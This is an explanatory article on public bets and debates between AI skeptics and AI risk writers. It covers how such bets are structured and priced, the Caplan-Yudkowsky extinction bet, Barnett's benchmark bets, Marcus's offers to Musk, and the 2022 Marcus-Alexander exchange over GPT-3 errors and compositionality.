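# Public bets and exchanges between AI skeptics and AI risk writers

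## The two groups of writers and how a public bet works

Since 2017, a small group of writers has argued in public, and sometimes bet money, over how soon artificial intelligence (AI) will match human ability and what will follow if it does. AI skeptics doubt that current methods will soon reach human-level ability or transform society. AI risk writers argue that advanced AI may arrive soon enough, and be dangerous enough, to threaten humanity. Much of the argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks, though the bettors write a new definition for each bet.

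### The writers

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, is the most visible skeptic. He testified alongside OpenAI CEO Sam Altman at a US Senate hearing in 2023. According to AFP's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down*, he considers large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind products such as ChatGPT, too flawed to deliver what their makers promise. He favors neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logical rules.

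Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who worked together at Princeton University, expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. Freddie deBoer, an essayist who writes mostly about education, mental illness and politics, expects economic life to stay recognizable. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, runs a blog called *Bet On It* and has made dozens of public bets, only a few of them about AI.

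The risk writers include Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog, Astral Codex Ten, has a large following among people who work on AI. Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI, left in 2024 and now directs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes forecasts and scenarios. His reputation rests largely on a 2021 blog post that tried to predict how the years to 2026 would go. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander (2025) wrote that it read like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the period. Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague at the AI Futures Project, came first in a forecasting program run by the RAND research institute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued for two decades that an AI much smarter than people would probably kill everyone.

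Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, does not fit neatly into either group. He expects fast progress and wants governments to prepare for it, and he took the optimistic side of a bet with Marcus in December 2024.

### Speed and danger

Readers of these exchanges often run together how fast AI will advance and how dangerous it is. Marcus shows why they should not.

Marcus doubts that AI will advance quickly. In his predictions for 2026, he ruled out AGI for that year and the next. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. He wrote that Alpöge had steered the work for months and that the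 pair had relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, and on a vast library of mathematics built for it, tools that have no equivalent in medicine or business.

Marcus campaigns against the dangers of AI. Marcus (2026), in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, published that September, called for a public boycott and for a pause in building AI that people cannot trust to follow instructions. He fears AI-made pathogens, wars that disinformation starts or escalates, and hacks that destroy critical infrastructure. He does not much fear extinction, because humans are resilient and live all over the planet. "My p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high," he wrote. "P(doom)" is the field's slang for the probability that AI wipes out humanity or comes close to doing so. Within weeks he had taken his case to television. PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus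 says* (2026) covered his objection to leaving safety to the companies, and Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reported his prediction that AI will lead to deaths.

These positions are consistent. Marcus thinks the danger comes from machines that are too unreliable for the power people give them, while Yudkowsky thinks it comes from machines that become too capable. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Yudkowsky argued that the methods behind the proof should extend to anything people can definitely test, including the work of making AI better. Both men therefore think that present methods do best where a machine can check the answer, but they disagree about how much of the world is like that.

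A bet on what AI can do by a given date helps settle how fast AI is advancing, but it leaves most of the disagreement about danger unresolved. If Marcus loses such a bet, the erratic systems he worries about have become more powerful, and if he wins, Yudkowsky can reply that the danger will come later.

### The parts of a bet

A usable bet needs a claim, a deadline, a measure of whether the claim came true, a judge to apply it, and stakes. People who make these bets call turning a vague disagreement into such a test "operationalization", and it is usually harder than finding the money.

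Marcus told AFP that in 2023 Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, offered to bet any sum that hallucinations, the confident falsehoods that LLMs produce, would disappear within three months. Marcus proposed $100,000 and Hoffman declined. By Marcus's account, they had a claim, a deadline and a proposed stake, but no measure (which systems, which questions, what error rate would count as gone) and nobody to judge the result. If Hoffman had accepted, they could have ended up disputing the terms.

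In an invented example, Ana doubts that AI will soon replace professionals, and Ben thinks it will. They bet on the number of accountants employed in the United States, according to government statistics. Ben wins if that number falls by 30% or more within five years, and otherwise Ana wins. Ana stakes $300 and Ben stakes $100.

Let p be the probability that Ana wins. She gains $100 with probability p and loses $300 with probability 1 − p, so her expected gain in dollars is

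100p − 300(1 − p) = 400p − 300.

This is zero when p = 300/400, or 75%. That is Ana's break-even probability, which is her stake divided by the sum of both stakes. Ben's is 100/400, or 25%. Because the two always add up to 100%, the same threshold applies to both bettors. Ana should accept only if she thinks her chance of winning is above 75%, and Ben only if he thinks her chance is below 75%. If she puts it at 90% and he puts it at 60%, each expects to gain $60, so both have reason to accept.

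Ana may win and still have been wrong about the odds. Suppose her true chance of winning was 60%, as Ben believed. In ten such bets, she would on average collect $100 six times and pay Ben $300 four times, for a net loss of $600. Nobody can tell from a single win whether she estimated the odds well or accepted bad terms and got lucky.

The result still carries some information. Suppose an onlooker initially thinks Ana's 90% and Ben's 60% are equally likely to be the right figure. After Ana wins, the onlooker should raise the probability that her figure is right, but only from 50% to 60%, since 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. If Ana won ten out of ten such bets, that probability would rise above 98%. This calculation assumes that the ten results are independent, but one breakthrough or slump could decide all the AI bets that fall due in the same few years.

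### Arguments for and against betting on beliefs

The pro-betting camp takes its slogan from the title of *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit*, by Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University. In 2012 the election forecaster Nate Silver offered a critic a bet on Barack Obama's re-election, and the public editor of *The New York Times*, which hosted Silver's blog, objected. Tabarrok (2012) replied that betting costs a bluffer more than it costs someone who means what they say, so willingness to bet is a sign of honest belief. He also answered the worry that a bet would give Silver a stake in Obama's victory. Silver's model put Obama's odds of winning at between three and four to one, a probability of 75% to 80%. An honest forecaster should accept either side of a bet at those odds, so Silver could let a coin toss choose his side.

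Tabarrok (2013), in *Bets and Beliefs*, argued that the prospect of a bet makes people think harder and speak more precisely, and that even small bets change what they say. The evidence is mixed. The blogger jefftk, in *Accepting Betting*, pointed to a 2013 experiment in which researchers asked 795 people factual questions about politics. Participants gave less partisan answers when they had something at stake, but the researchers did not show that the answers were more accurate.

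Caplan puts more weight on records than on single results. In *What a Bet Shows*, he compared one bet to a tennis match and a betting record to a ranking. Since nobody has time to weigh every commentator's arguments, he suggests that readers start by ignoring those who refuse to bet. In January 2021, he wrote on the economics site Econlib that he expected his own record to reach 22 wins out of 22 within two weeks. In the comments, readers made the good objection that Caplan tends to bet at even odds that nothing dramatic will happen. Such bets win in most years, but one upheaval can wipe out the gains if the bet was at longer odds. This matters for AI because the skeptic nearly always bets on continuity. A string of skeptical wins is therefore to be expected whether or not a sudden change is coming.

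Tyler Cowen, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution with Tabarrok, has long been Caplan's main opponent on betting. He fears that a duty to bet would become "a tax upon ideas". Caplan partly agreed in *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, conceding that the duty burdens people who think out loud, though in his view only those who refuse to back down when listeners correct them. Cowen also regards small personal bets as something like loyalty to a sports team, and looks for people's real beliefs in how they spend their money and time. The economist Noah Smith argued that the risk of a bet depends on what else the bettor owns, a point Caplan quoted and disputed in *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation*. Someone whose savings are in AI companies might sensibly bet against AI progress as insurance, and the bet would then reveal little about what that person expects. Tabarrok replied that most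 personal bets are hard to use as insurance because they concern questions on which no one can buy or sell anything else.

The economist Scott Sumner raised more practical objections at Econlib in December 2024. A $50 win is not worth the trouble to him, and strangers may not pay. He would need his wife's agreement to bet a sum large enough to matter, and a bet with a small expected profit can still be a bad one for a couple who would hate to lose the money. People differ in their tolerance for risk, so a refusal may reflect caution about money rather than a lack of confidence. Sumner also expected a public bettor to face endless challenges, some too vague to resolve. Dourado, in *Some points on betting*, defends the practice but grants that so many challenges must be exhausting for someone as well known as Cowen.

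If a bet is worded vaguely, the bettors can end up arguing over a definition and lose sight of the question they cared about. But drafting the terms can be the most useful part of a bet. Don Geddis, a reader who replied to Sumner, observed that friends who try to make a bet precise often discover that they never disagreed.

Long bets also tie up money. Suppose Ana and Ben hand their stakes to a third party who pays no interest, when each could have earned 5% a year elsewhere. After five years, Ana's $300 would have grown to about $383. To expect as much from the $400 pot, she needs a 96% chance of winning, so she would now refuse the bet at 90%. Ben's $100 would have grown to about $128, so he needs a 32% chance instead of 25%. They can avoid this by keeping their money and promising to pay later, but then each has to trust the other for five years.

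Someone who bets that AI will kill everyone can never collect, so no odds make an ordinary bet worth taking. Instead, the skeptic has to pay first and get repaid with a premium if the world survives, as Caplan did in a bet with Yudkowsky. Anyone who expects AI to make the world extremely rich faces a milder form of the problem, since an extra $100 would matter little in that world.

A reader can ask three questions about any bet or public challenge. What was the broad dispute? What narrow claim did the two sides test? How much evidence does the result give about the broad dispute? Ana and Ben disagree about whether AI will replace professionals, and they tested a count of accountants. Ben could win because of a recession or because the work moved overseas, even if AI played no part. Ana could win even if AI did the books perfectly well, because the law still required a person to sign them.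 Their result would be fair evidence about jobs in one profession, weaker evidence about what AI can do, and almost no evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

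## Early bets and Gary Marcus's challenges to Elon Musk, 2017 to 2024

### A bet on the end of the world

In January 2017, Caplan and Yudkowsky agreed to a bet on human extinction. Under the terms that Caplan (2017) published, Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless "nonaligned AI" ends the world before 1 January 2030. "Nonaligned" here means roughly that the AI is outside human control and uses the world's resources in ways that people would not value.

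Caplan paid Yudkowsky the $100 in advance, so Yudkowsky could spend it even if he turns out to be right. If Caplan is right, both men should still be alive to settle the bet.

Yudkowsky wrote the terms. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, whatever AI has done to them. Yudkowsky cannot avoid losing by claiming that the world is a simulation or that a hidden AI is fooling everyone. One of Caplan's readers pointed out that Caplan would win even if AI started a war that killed most of humanity.

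Leaving interest aside, the odds are even. Caplan loses $100 if the world ends and gains $100 if it survives, so the break-even probability of doom is 50%. The 13-year wait lowers that figure. Let q be the probability that AI ends the world before 2030, and suppose both men count money as worth 2% less for every year they have to wait for it. In 2017, the promised $200 is then worth about $155, and the bet breaks even when

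155(1 − q) = 100,

which gives a q of about 35%. At 5.5% a year, the $200 is worth only $100 in 2017, and q falls to zero.

Caplan saw the deal mainly as a bet that interest rates would stay below 5.5% after inflation, because at that rate he could double his money without Yudkowsky's help. Sumner, commenting on the post, thought it looked like an ordinary loan, since the end of the world would cancel his mortgage too. This is a good objection because a person who expects doom can borrow from a bank instead, and if the bank charges less than 5.5% above inflation, its loan is the better deal no matter how likely doom is. Yudkowsky's acceptance therefore does not show that he put the chance of doom above 35%, or above any other figure.

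Yudkowsky said as much in the comments. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, betting that the Go program AlphaGo would not beat the champion Lee Sedol and that Donald Trump would not win the presidency. Caplan kept winning his bets. Yudkowsky joked that he wanted to exploit both streaks by getting Caplan to bet on the world's survival, and warned readers that the bet was not necessarily "a strong epistemic stance". He added that survival until 2030 had seemed the most he could reasonably ask for.

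For nine years nobody else took the same terms. In April 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reported that Caplan had paid $250 to Greg Colbourn, who will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world still exists on 1 January 2030. Doubling the money in under four years implies an interest rate of about 21% a year, so this bet is much harder to explain as a low-interest loan. With the same 2% discount rate as before, Colbourn breaks even only if he puts the chance of doom at about 46%. Caplan remarked that he had never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last years, as he thinks a sincere one would.

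Both bets test whether extinction comes by a particular date. If people are alive in 2030, that disproves predictions that AI would kill everyone by then, but not predictions that it will do so in 2040. A reader using the name "entirelyuseless" described an older bet that comes closer to testing whether superintelligence is dangerous. In 2008 he paid Yudkowsky $10, and he collects $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody builds a nonaligned superintelligence and the world survives it.

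### Barnett and Besiroglu's seven tests

In April 2022, a post on the forum LessWrong gave a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous in three to seven years. It urged the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, to sound the alarm. The researchers Barnett and Besiroglu thought this was overstated and replied with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They listed seven achievements and bet that no more than one of them would happen by a set deadline. They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026 and asked for three-to-one odds in their favor for 1 January 2030.

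Matthew Barnett later went back over the list and found fault with nearly all of it.

| Test | What had to happen | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Above 80% in every subject | Guessing scores 25%, and the trend pointed past 90% within a few years |
| Size of a training run | 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or computing that would cost $1 billion to rent | The existing growth trend would cross the line easily in 3.5 years |
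| MATH, a set of competition problems | Above 90%, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems are routine |
| APPS, a set of programming problems | Above 80% of the hardest problems at the first attempt | Incorrect programs could pass |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | A gold medal on unseen questions | Others had probably exaggerated the difficulty |
| Household robot | Washes and stacks dishes at near-human speed, with errors in under 1% of runs | He still expected to be right |
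| Tesla's self-driving system | Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | He had misjudged what human-level driving amounts to |

Two people accepted. Tomás B. put $500 against $500 on the 2026 deadline. Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 deadline, so he needed to be at least 75% sure that two or more of the seven would happen.

Barnett wrote at the time that he had a more than 50% chance of losing the 2030 bet. Offering it was still consistent with that view, because he stood to gain three times what he risked and so needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even. The offer therefore did not imply that he thought AGI was unlikely before 2030.

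Barnett lost his confidence before the summer ended. After a new model did far better than expected on MATH, he downloaded the problems and looked through them for the first time. He had relied on other people's descriptions and on a widely quoted record of 6.9%, which turned out to come from a modified version of GPT-2, a small and already old model. He concluded that the test was easy, and he thought this mattered more than any surprise about the models. A reader disagreed, arguing that if models had been this capable all along, that was also evidence for shorter timelines.

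Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023 and Besiroglu on 23 December 2023, both more than two years before the first deadline, so no judge had to assess the seven tests. AI systems have since passed the mathematics tests. OpenAI's o1 model scored about 95% on a 500-problem sample of MATH in 2024, and in July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on that year's Olympiad problems. Two achievements were enough to lose the bet. The robot and Tesla tests are harder for outsiders to judge because the terms demand published error rates, which for the Tesla must include mistakes that a human driver stepped in to prevent.

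Losing the bet changed Barnett's mind less than a reader might expect. He wrote in a later comment that his median date for AGI had moved from about 2030 to 2025 if AGI meant scoring very highly on college exams, and from about 2070 to 2047 if it meant radically transforming the human condition. He had always seen a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and reshaping the economy, and nearly all of the seven tests measured benchmark performance.

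### Caplan's economics exams

By January 2023 Barnett was betting on the other side. Tabarrok had told Caplan that AI could already beat most of their economics students, so Caplan gave ChatGPT the midterm from his autumn labor economics course. It scored 31 out of 100. In *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*, Caplan took this as a sign that enthusiasts were sharing only the best output. Barnett thought a D was astonishing because ten years earlier hardly any program could answer such questions coherently, and he challenged Caplan to bet on AI's future progress.

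Caplan published the terms of his bet with Barnett in *AI Bet!*. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choosing, which gets one attempt at each. He will grade the answers as he would a student's. Barnett wins if the AI earns an A or A− on at least five of the six exams. The loser owes $500, and Barnett paid his $500 in advance. Barnett can appeal to Tabarrok if he thinks an exam or a grade is unfair, and Tabarrok may replace the exam with an earlier one.

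Caplan argued from base rates, the record of similar events in the past. He estimated that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver. One reader replied that this rule would be right nearly every time but would miss every technology that does change the world.

Within three months, a reader gave the same exam to GPT-4, OpenAI's new model. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave it 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. He had expected a C that year, a B in three years, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each of the six exams were equally likely to get an A or a B, the chance of five or more As would be 7 in 64, or about 11%, so his own forecast had made him close to 90% likely to win. Now he put his chance at 10% to 15%, and only through luck. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote, though he did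 not concede the bet.

Barnett ran the exam separately in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* and gave the model 66, also an A. Although both runs earned an A, GPT-4 gave different answers when asked whether evidence that credit markets work badly should make a selfish student more eager to stay in school. It answered "true" for Barnett and earned full marks, but "false" in Caplan's run, where it got 4 out of 10. In both runs it failed a simple supply-and-demand question about licensing car mechanics. Barnett was not yet sure that the model could get As on five out of six exams.

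Caplan also suspected data contamination, since his blog post with the model answers might have entered GPT-4's training data. Friends assured him that it had not, but he tested GPT-4 anyway on an exam from a course he had never taught before. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, published in April 2023, he reported that it scored 74 out of 90 and beat every student, and wrote, "This is the real deal."

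Results differed on other economists' exams. *GPT-4 Fails Economics*, by a teacher at the University of Rochester, described the same model scoring 4 out of 90 on questions from a second-year course. Several of Caplan's questions were about what a named author had argued, which suits a system trained on an enormous amount of text. His readers also complained that some of his marking rewarded agreement with his politics. These doubts concern how much economics the model understood, and they matter less for who wins, because the bet depends on Caplan's own exams and grading. By February 2025, traders on Manifold, a prediction market where the price of a bet on an outcome works as an estimate of its probability, gave him a 7% chance of winning.

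Caplan gave up his belief that the software was overrated but kept most of his other views about AI. When he later made a bet with Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, he still expected AI to take decades to change the economy, as electricity had (*My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*).

### Marcus's five tests for Musk

On 30 May 2022, Elon Musk tweeted that 2029 felt like a pivotal year and added, "I'd be surprised if we don't have AGI by then" (quoted in The Next Web's *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet*, 2022). The next day, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus offered to bet $100,000 that Musk was wrong.

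In much of the letter, Marcus explains why he thought seven years was too short. Musk had been promising self-driving cars within about two years since 2015. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, handles common situations well but copes badly with rare ones, which keep arising. A few weeks earlier, a Tesla summoned remotely by its owner had driven into a $3 million jet at a mostly empty airport. Marcus also argued that intelligence consists of many abilities and that engineers had no good method for combining them. When a deep learning system failed, they could only add data or layers and try again. He did not consider these problems unsolvable, but he expected that solving them would require inventing new techniques and getting them to work together.

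He defined AGI as flexible, general intelligence that is at least as resourceful and reliable as a person's. Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder whom Marcus credits with coining the term in its current sense, said he was happy with that. To make it testable, Marcus adapted five predictions that he had written with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. In 2029, he predicted, AI would not be able to:

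1. watch a movie and say accurately what is going on, including who the characters are and what drives them;
2. read a novel and reliably answer questions about plot, character and motivation that go beyond the literal text;
3. work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen;
4. reliably write bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines from a plain-language description or by talking with a non-expert, without just gluing existing libraries together;
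5. take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature and convert them into a form that a computer can check.

Musk would win if AI managed at least three of the tasks. Marcus reasoned that managing only one or two would still leave out the "general" in AGI. In June 2024 he clarified that a single system had to pass all three. That follows from his reasoning, but a bettor who had signed in 2022 could fairly have objected to a new condition two years later.

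The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the offer, others followed, and by 3 June it had quickly grown to $500,000. That day, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) made their case in Fortune, in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. Kevin Kelly of the Long Now Foundation offered to host the bet on the foundation's site, beside an earlier bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor. Marcus told VentureBeat (2022) that he would welcome a public debate "with or without cash on the line". On 7 June he noted that Musk still had not replied.

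Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* (2022) treated the affair as another case of people inventing a new definition of AGI whenever the subject comes up. Alexander also saw a flaw in the second test. Language models could already discuss famous novels because their training data was full of other people's discussions, so he assumed Marcus meant a new book that nobody had written about. He found that the odds on Metaculus, a forecasting site, favored Musk. According to the passage kept in Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Gary Marcus*, he concluded that anyone else with a spare $500,000 could expect to make money by stepping in for Musk.

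Forecasters had become even more confident by January 2025, when Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* showed a related question with a 96% forecast that more than two of the five would happen before 2030. The forecasts were 99% for the novel and 90% for the proofs. Four of the five need no robot, so an AI could beat Marcus without doing the kitchen task.

It is less clear how anyone would have judged the tests, because Marcus left the ground rules for later, and "reliably" could mean nine novels out of ten or 999 out of 1,000. Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* loosened "bug-free" before the market opened because the original wording was impossible to test. The market stood at 80% in July 2025. It was also unclear whether "in 2029" meant the start of the year or the end. The fifth test is the easiest to check,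 since a program like Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it. For the other four, the missing details would have mattered a great deal, because Marcus's main complaint about AI is that it is unreliable, and a strict judge and a lenient one could reach opposite verdicts on the same system. Some of his criteria got a proper judging procedure when he and Brundage signed their bet in December 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* drew the bet's ten tasks from two of Marcus's earlier essays and appointed a panel.

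### The second offer, and what silence shows

In April 2024 Musk made a shorter-term prediction, saying in a live audio discussion on X that AI smarter than any one human would probably arrive "around the end of next year". Marcus offered to bet $1 million that it would not. Moments later Damion Hankejh, an investor who runs the company ingk.com, proposed raising the sum to $10 million. Marcus offered Musk the larger bet in another open letter, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. Musk did not take up this offer either.

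Marcus would very probably have won, because by the end of 2025 no AI was smarter than every human in the ordinary sense of the word. The best systems beat experts at some tasks and failed at others that most people find easy. But the letter specified no tests, so with $10 million at stake the two sides would have had good reason to dispute what "smarter" meant. This bet was much safer for Marcus than the one in 2022 because it gave Musk about 20 months instead of seven years, and being right about 2025 does little to support his doubts about 2029.

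Wadhwa and Marcus argued in Fortune that Musk should take the bet if he believed his forecast, and otherwise admit it was an off-the-cuff hunch. At even money, someone who would be "surprised" by the absence of AGI should expect to profit. But they granted that half a million dollars was "chump change" to perhaps the richest person in the world, so Musk had little to gain financially even if he was certain of winning. He would also have had to negotiate the terms and face seven years of headlines about them. His silence is equally consistent with bluffing and with being confident but busy.

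The offers show more about Marcus. He named a sum that mattered to him and described in advance what would prove him wrong, which Musk had not done. This is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Marcus risked less if Musk was unlikely to accept.

Barnett and Besiroglu's offer is a better test of what silence means, because it was open to a whole forum and the outcome is known. Many LessWrong readers expected AGI soon, but only two took the bet, and the rest passed up one they would have won. One reader later wondered whether this showed a gap between what people believed and what they said. Others had given reasons at the time for staying out. A person who expects catastrophe has little use for money in 2030, and the 2030 version tied up the taker's stake for almost eight years for a gain of a third. The odds also didn't match the original post, which had claimed a chance of about 30%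 that the dangerous period had begun. The 2030 bet made sense only for someone at least 75% sure of a related but weaker claim. Barnett thought that few people had noticed how weak the benchmarks were. In his retrospective he was "surprised more people didn't want to bet us", since anyone who knew the tests well could have seen that the predictions were poor.

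## Marcus and Alexander on whether larger models fix AI's errors, June 2022

Within a week of his first letter to Musk, Marcus was in another argument, with Alexander, about what an AI system's mistakes reveal. Alexander had tried to design stained-glass windows with DALL-E 2, OpenAI's program for turning written descriptions into pictures. It kept muddling his instructions, and he predicted that a few months of research would fix most of these errors. A commenter called Vitor replied that following such instructions requires a real internal model of the world, and the two made a bet on it. *My Bet* explains why Alexander was confident.

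### Fifteen questions that earlier models had failed

Alexander thought arguments about AI ran in a cycle. Somebody, "usually Gary Marcus", shows that an impressive new system fails at trivial tasks and concludes that those tasks need true intelligence. Within months or years a bigger system of the same kind does them, and the critics find slightly harder ones. To illustrate this, Alexander gave a newer OpenAI language model questions that Marcus had used against older ones.

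The first nine came from *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, which Marcus wrote for the online magazine The Gradient in January 2020. Marcus treated GPT-2 as a test of the "blank slate" theory, associated with John Locke, that a mind can learn nearly everything from experience with very little built-in structure. GPT-2 had learned from 40 gigabytes of web text and started with no knowledge of grammar, objects, space or time. It wrote fluently but lost track of simple events. When Marcus typed the start of a sentence about putting two trophies on a table and then adding another, it gave the total as five. He concluded that predicting words is different from working out what has happened, and that the experiment had so far failed.

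Alexander gave the same openings to an improved version of GPT-3, which is roughly a hundred times larger than GPT-2. Five of the nine continuations were clearly right, including the number of trophies. Two were wrong. In one, GPT-3 put keys left in a pub into the speaker's purse, and in the other it mishandled a question about a broken water bottle. The other two were debatable. GPT-3 chose Spanish as the fluent language of someone who grew up in Trenton, New Jersey, but Marcus wanted English. Alexander thought Spanish was a sensible guess, since Americans rarely tell each other that they speak fluent English. When he reworded the opening to ask about the person's likely first language, GPT-3 answered English. He counted five to seven of the nine continuations as correct.

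The other six came from an August 2020 article in *MIT Technology Review*, in which Marcus and Ernest Davis showed the original GPT-3 failing. In one, a thirsty person drinks cranberry juice mixed with a teaspoon of grape juice, and the original GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." The improved version got four of the six right. Alexander gave it another half mark for a story about a lawyer with stained trousers. In its continuation, the lawyer still wore a bathing suit to court but had an apology ready.

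Alexander did not claim to have refuted Marcus, because programmers could fix every complaint about ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that matched keywords, without making it intelligent. He argued that none of these failures had shown whatever GPT was missing, since each "gets corrected within a year or two". He overstated this, as he himself marked three of the 15 answers as still plainly wrong.

### Marcus's reply and a fuller rerun

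Marcus replied the next day in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, accepting that a correct answer to any given question had become more likely but seeing "zero qualitative change". He and Davis had used their examples to probe for general weaknesses, such as poor physical reasoning or losing track of who is where. If a new model passes one example but fails a slightly different one, the weakness is still there. OpenAI also kept its training data secret, so outsiders could not rule out that it had added the published questions.

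He gave a new example. Davis had asked GPT-3 when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again, and it answered nine months. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, Davis (2022) tried other wordings. One answer mentioned the resurrection of the dead on Judgment Day, while another was "never", which is correct. Davis acknowledged that he had chosen these examples partly because GPT-3 failed on them.

Davis also found a flaw in Alexander's method. Alexander had rerun only questions that the older models got wrong, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration. GPT-3's answers also vary from one run to the next. A model that gets each question right half the time will get about half of its old failures right on a second attempt without having improved.

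In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) reran the whole 2020 collection, including the earlier successes. They counted 45% of the 2020 answers and 50% of the 2022 answers as successes. In one question, six frogs are on a log, two leave, and three join. The 2020 version had correctly answered seven, but the 2022 version answered five. Davis and Marcus granted that the new answers were less bizarre and stayed on topic better.

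Their numbers also call for caution because the 2022 run had only 80 questions, few enough for chance to produce a five-point difference. They marked strictly, failing an otherwise good answer because it suggested asking a waiter for a fork to eat soup. They had also chosen the original questions partly by trying them on a game powered by a version of GPT-3 and dropping those it handled well.

Surge AI, which collects human judgments for AI developers, gave five of Marcus's openings to people. Six of the 15 who continued the lawyer's story sent him to court in the bathing suit, and half of those who got the keys question moved the keys out of the pub. Many were obviously joking. A person who jokes about a bathing suit in court knows why it is funny, but the same sentence from GPT-3 could be a joke, an imitation of one or a misunderstanding, so an open-ended story is a poor test of whether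 a program understands the scene.

### Why stacked cubes are a test of structure

Marcus expected the same kinds of failure to return because of an older theory about how minds represent the world. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that neural networks could not explain why anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They called this property of thought "systematicity". It is easy to explain if the mind stores thoughts as structured expressions, with one slot for the person who loves and another for the person loved, because swapping the contents of the slots produces the second thought. A neural network consists of simple units that add up incoming signals, and its memory lies in the strengths of the connections between them. It has no built-in slots, so it could learn one thought without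 the other.

Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed one exception, that a network might learn to carry out operations on structured symbols, as a computer's circuits do when they run a program. *Systematicity redux* describes the resulting dilemma: a network that cannot explain systematicity is a poor theory of the mind, and one that explains it by building symbols inside itself is no alternative to the symbolic theory. This also makes the symbolic theory hard to test by looking only at a network's behavior, because if the network succeeds, its defenders can credit learning and Fodor and Pylyshyn's followers can credit symbols that the network has built.

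Marcus took up the argument in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. Researchers in the 1980s had added hidden layers, extra units between a network's input and output, and many thought this a great advance. Marcus argued that networks with these layers still lacked compositionality, the ability to understand a whole from its parts and the relations between them. In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?* (2022), he illustrated the problem with arithmetic. Google's Minerva model could multiply two-digit numbers but failed on unfamiliar four-digit ones, whereas a person who understands the rule can apply it to numbers of any length. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he had proposed building his preferred neurosymbolic hybrids around models of the world.

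Colored cubes provide a simple test of this. "A red cube on a blue cube" and "a blue cube on a red cube" contain the same words. A program that only matches keywords can draw a red cube and a blue cube, stacked, but it has to guess which goes on top. Knowledge of the world does not help, because neither arrangement is more natural, so the program will be right about half the time. To be right every time, it must connect each color to a cube and each cube to a position. OpenAI's own researchers reported that DALL-E 2 could not do this reliably.

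In *Horse rides astronaut*, Marcus noted that Google's image program Imagen could draw an astronaut riding a horse but failed in all four published attempts at a horse riding an astronaut. A Google scientist then got the second picture by rewording the request. Marcus inferred that Imagen could draw the scene but had not understood the plain sentence. He also came to doubt that it had understood the first request, because a program can guess that the astronaut is the rider without using the word order.

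The AI researcher Felix Hill drew a different lesson from models of this kind. He granted that the first DALL-E did worse with stacked cubes than with a hedgehog made of lettuce. But symbolic designs had worked badly for language in general, and in the best models background knowledge affected every stage of processing. Hill took this as a sign that language is less like mathematics than the symbolic theory assumes.

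### Alexander on shallow and deep pattern-matching

Alexander replied later that week. He doubted that world-modeling is a separate faculty that pattern-matchers lack. He argued that a mass of neurons first learns shallow patterns, such as the edges of objects, and with more neurons and experience learns deeper ones, the deepest of which work as a model of the world. He therefore saw the difference between matching patterns and understanding as one of degree. He noted that when one part of the brain dies, another can usually take over, which suggests that the parts start out much alike. Evolution also had only about five million years to turn a chimpanzee-like brain into a human one, which he thought was long enough to enlarge it but not to invent a fundamentally new design.

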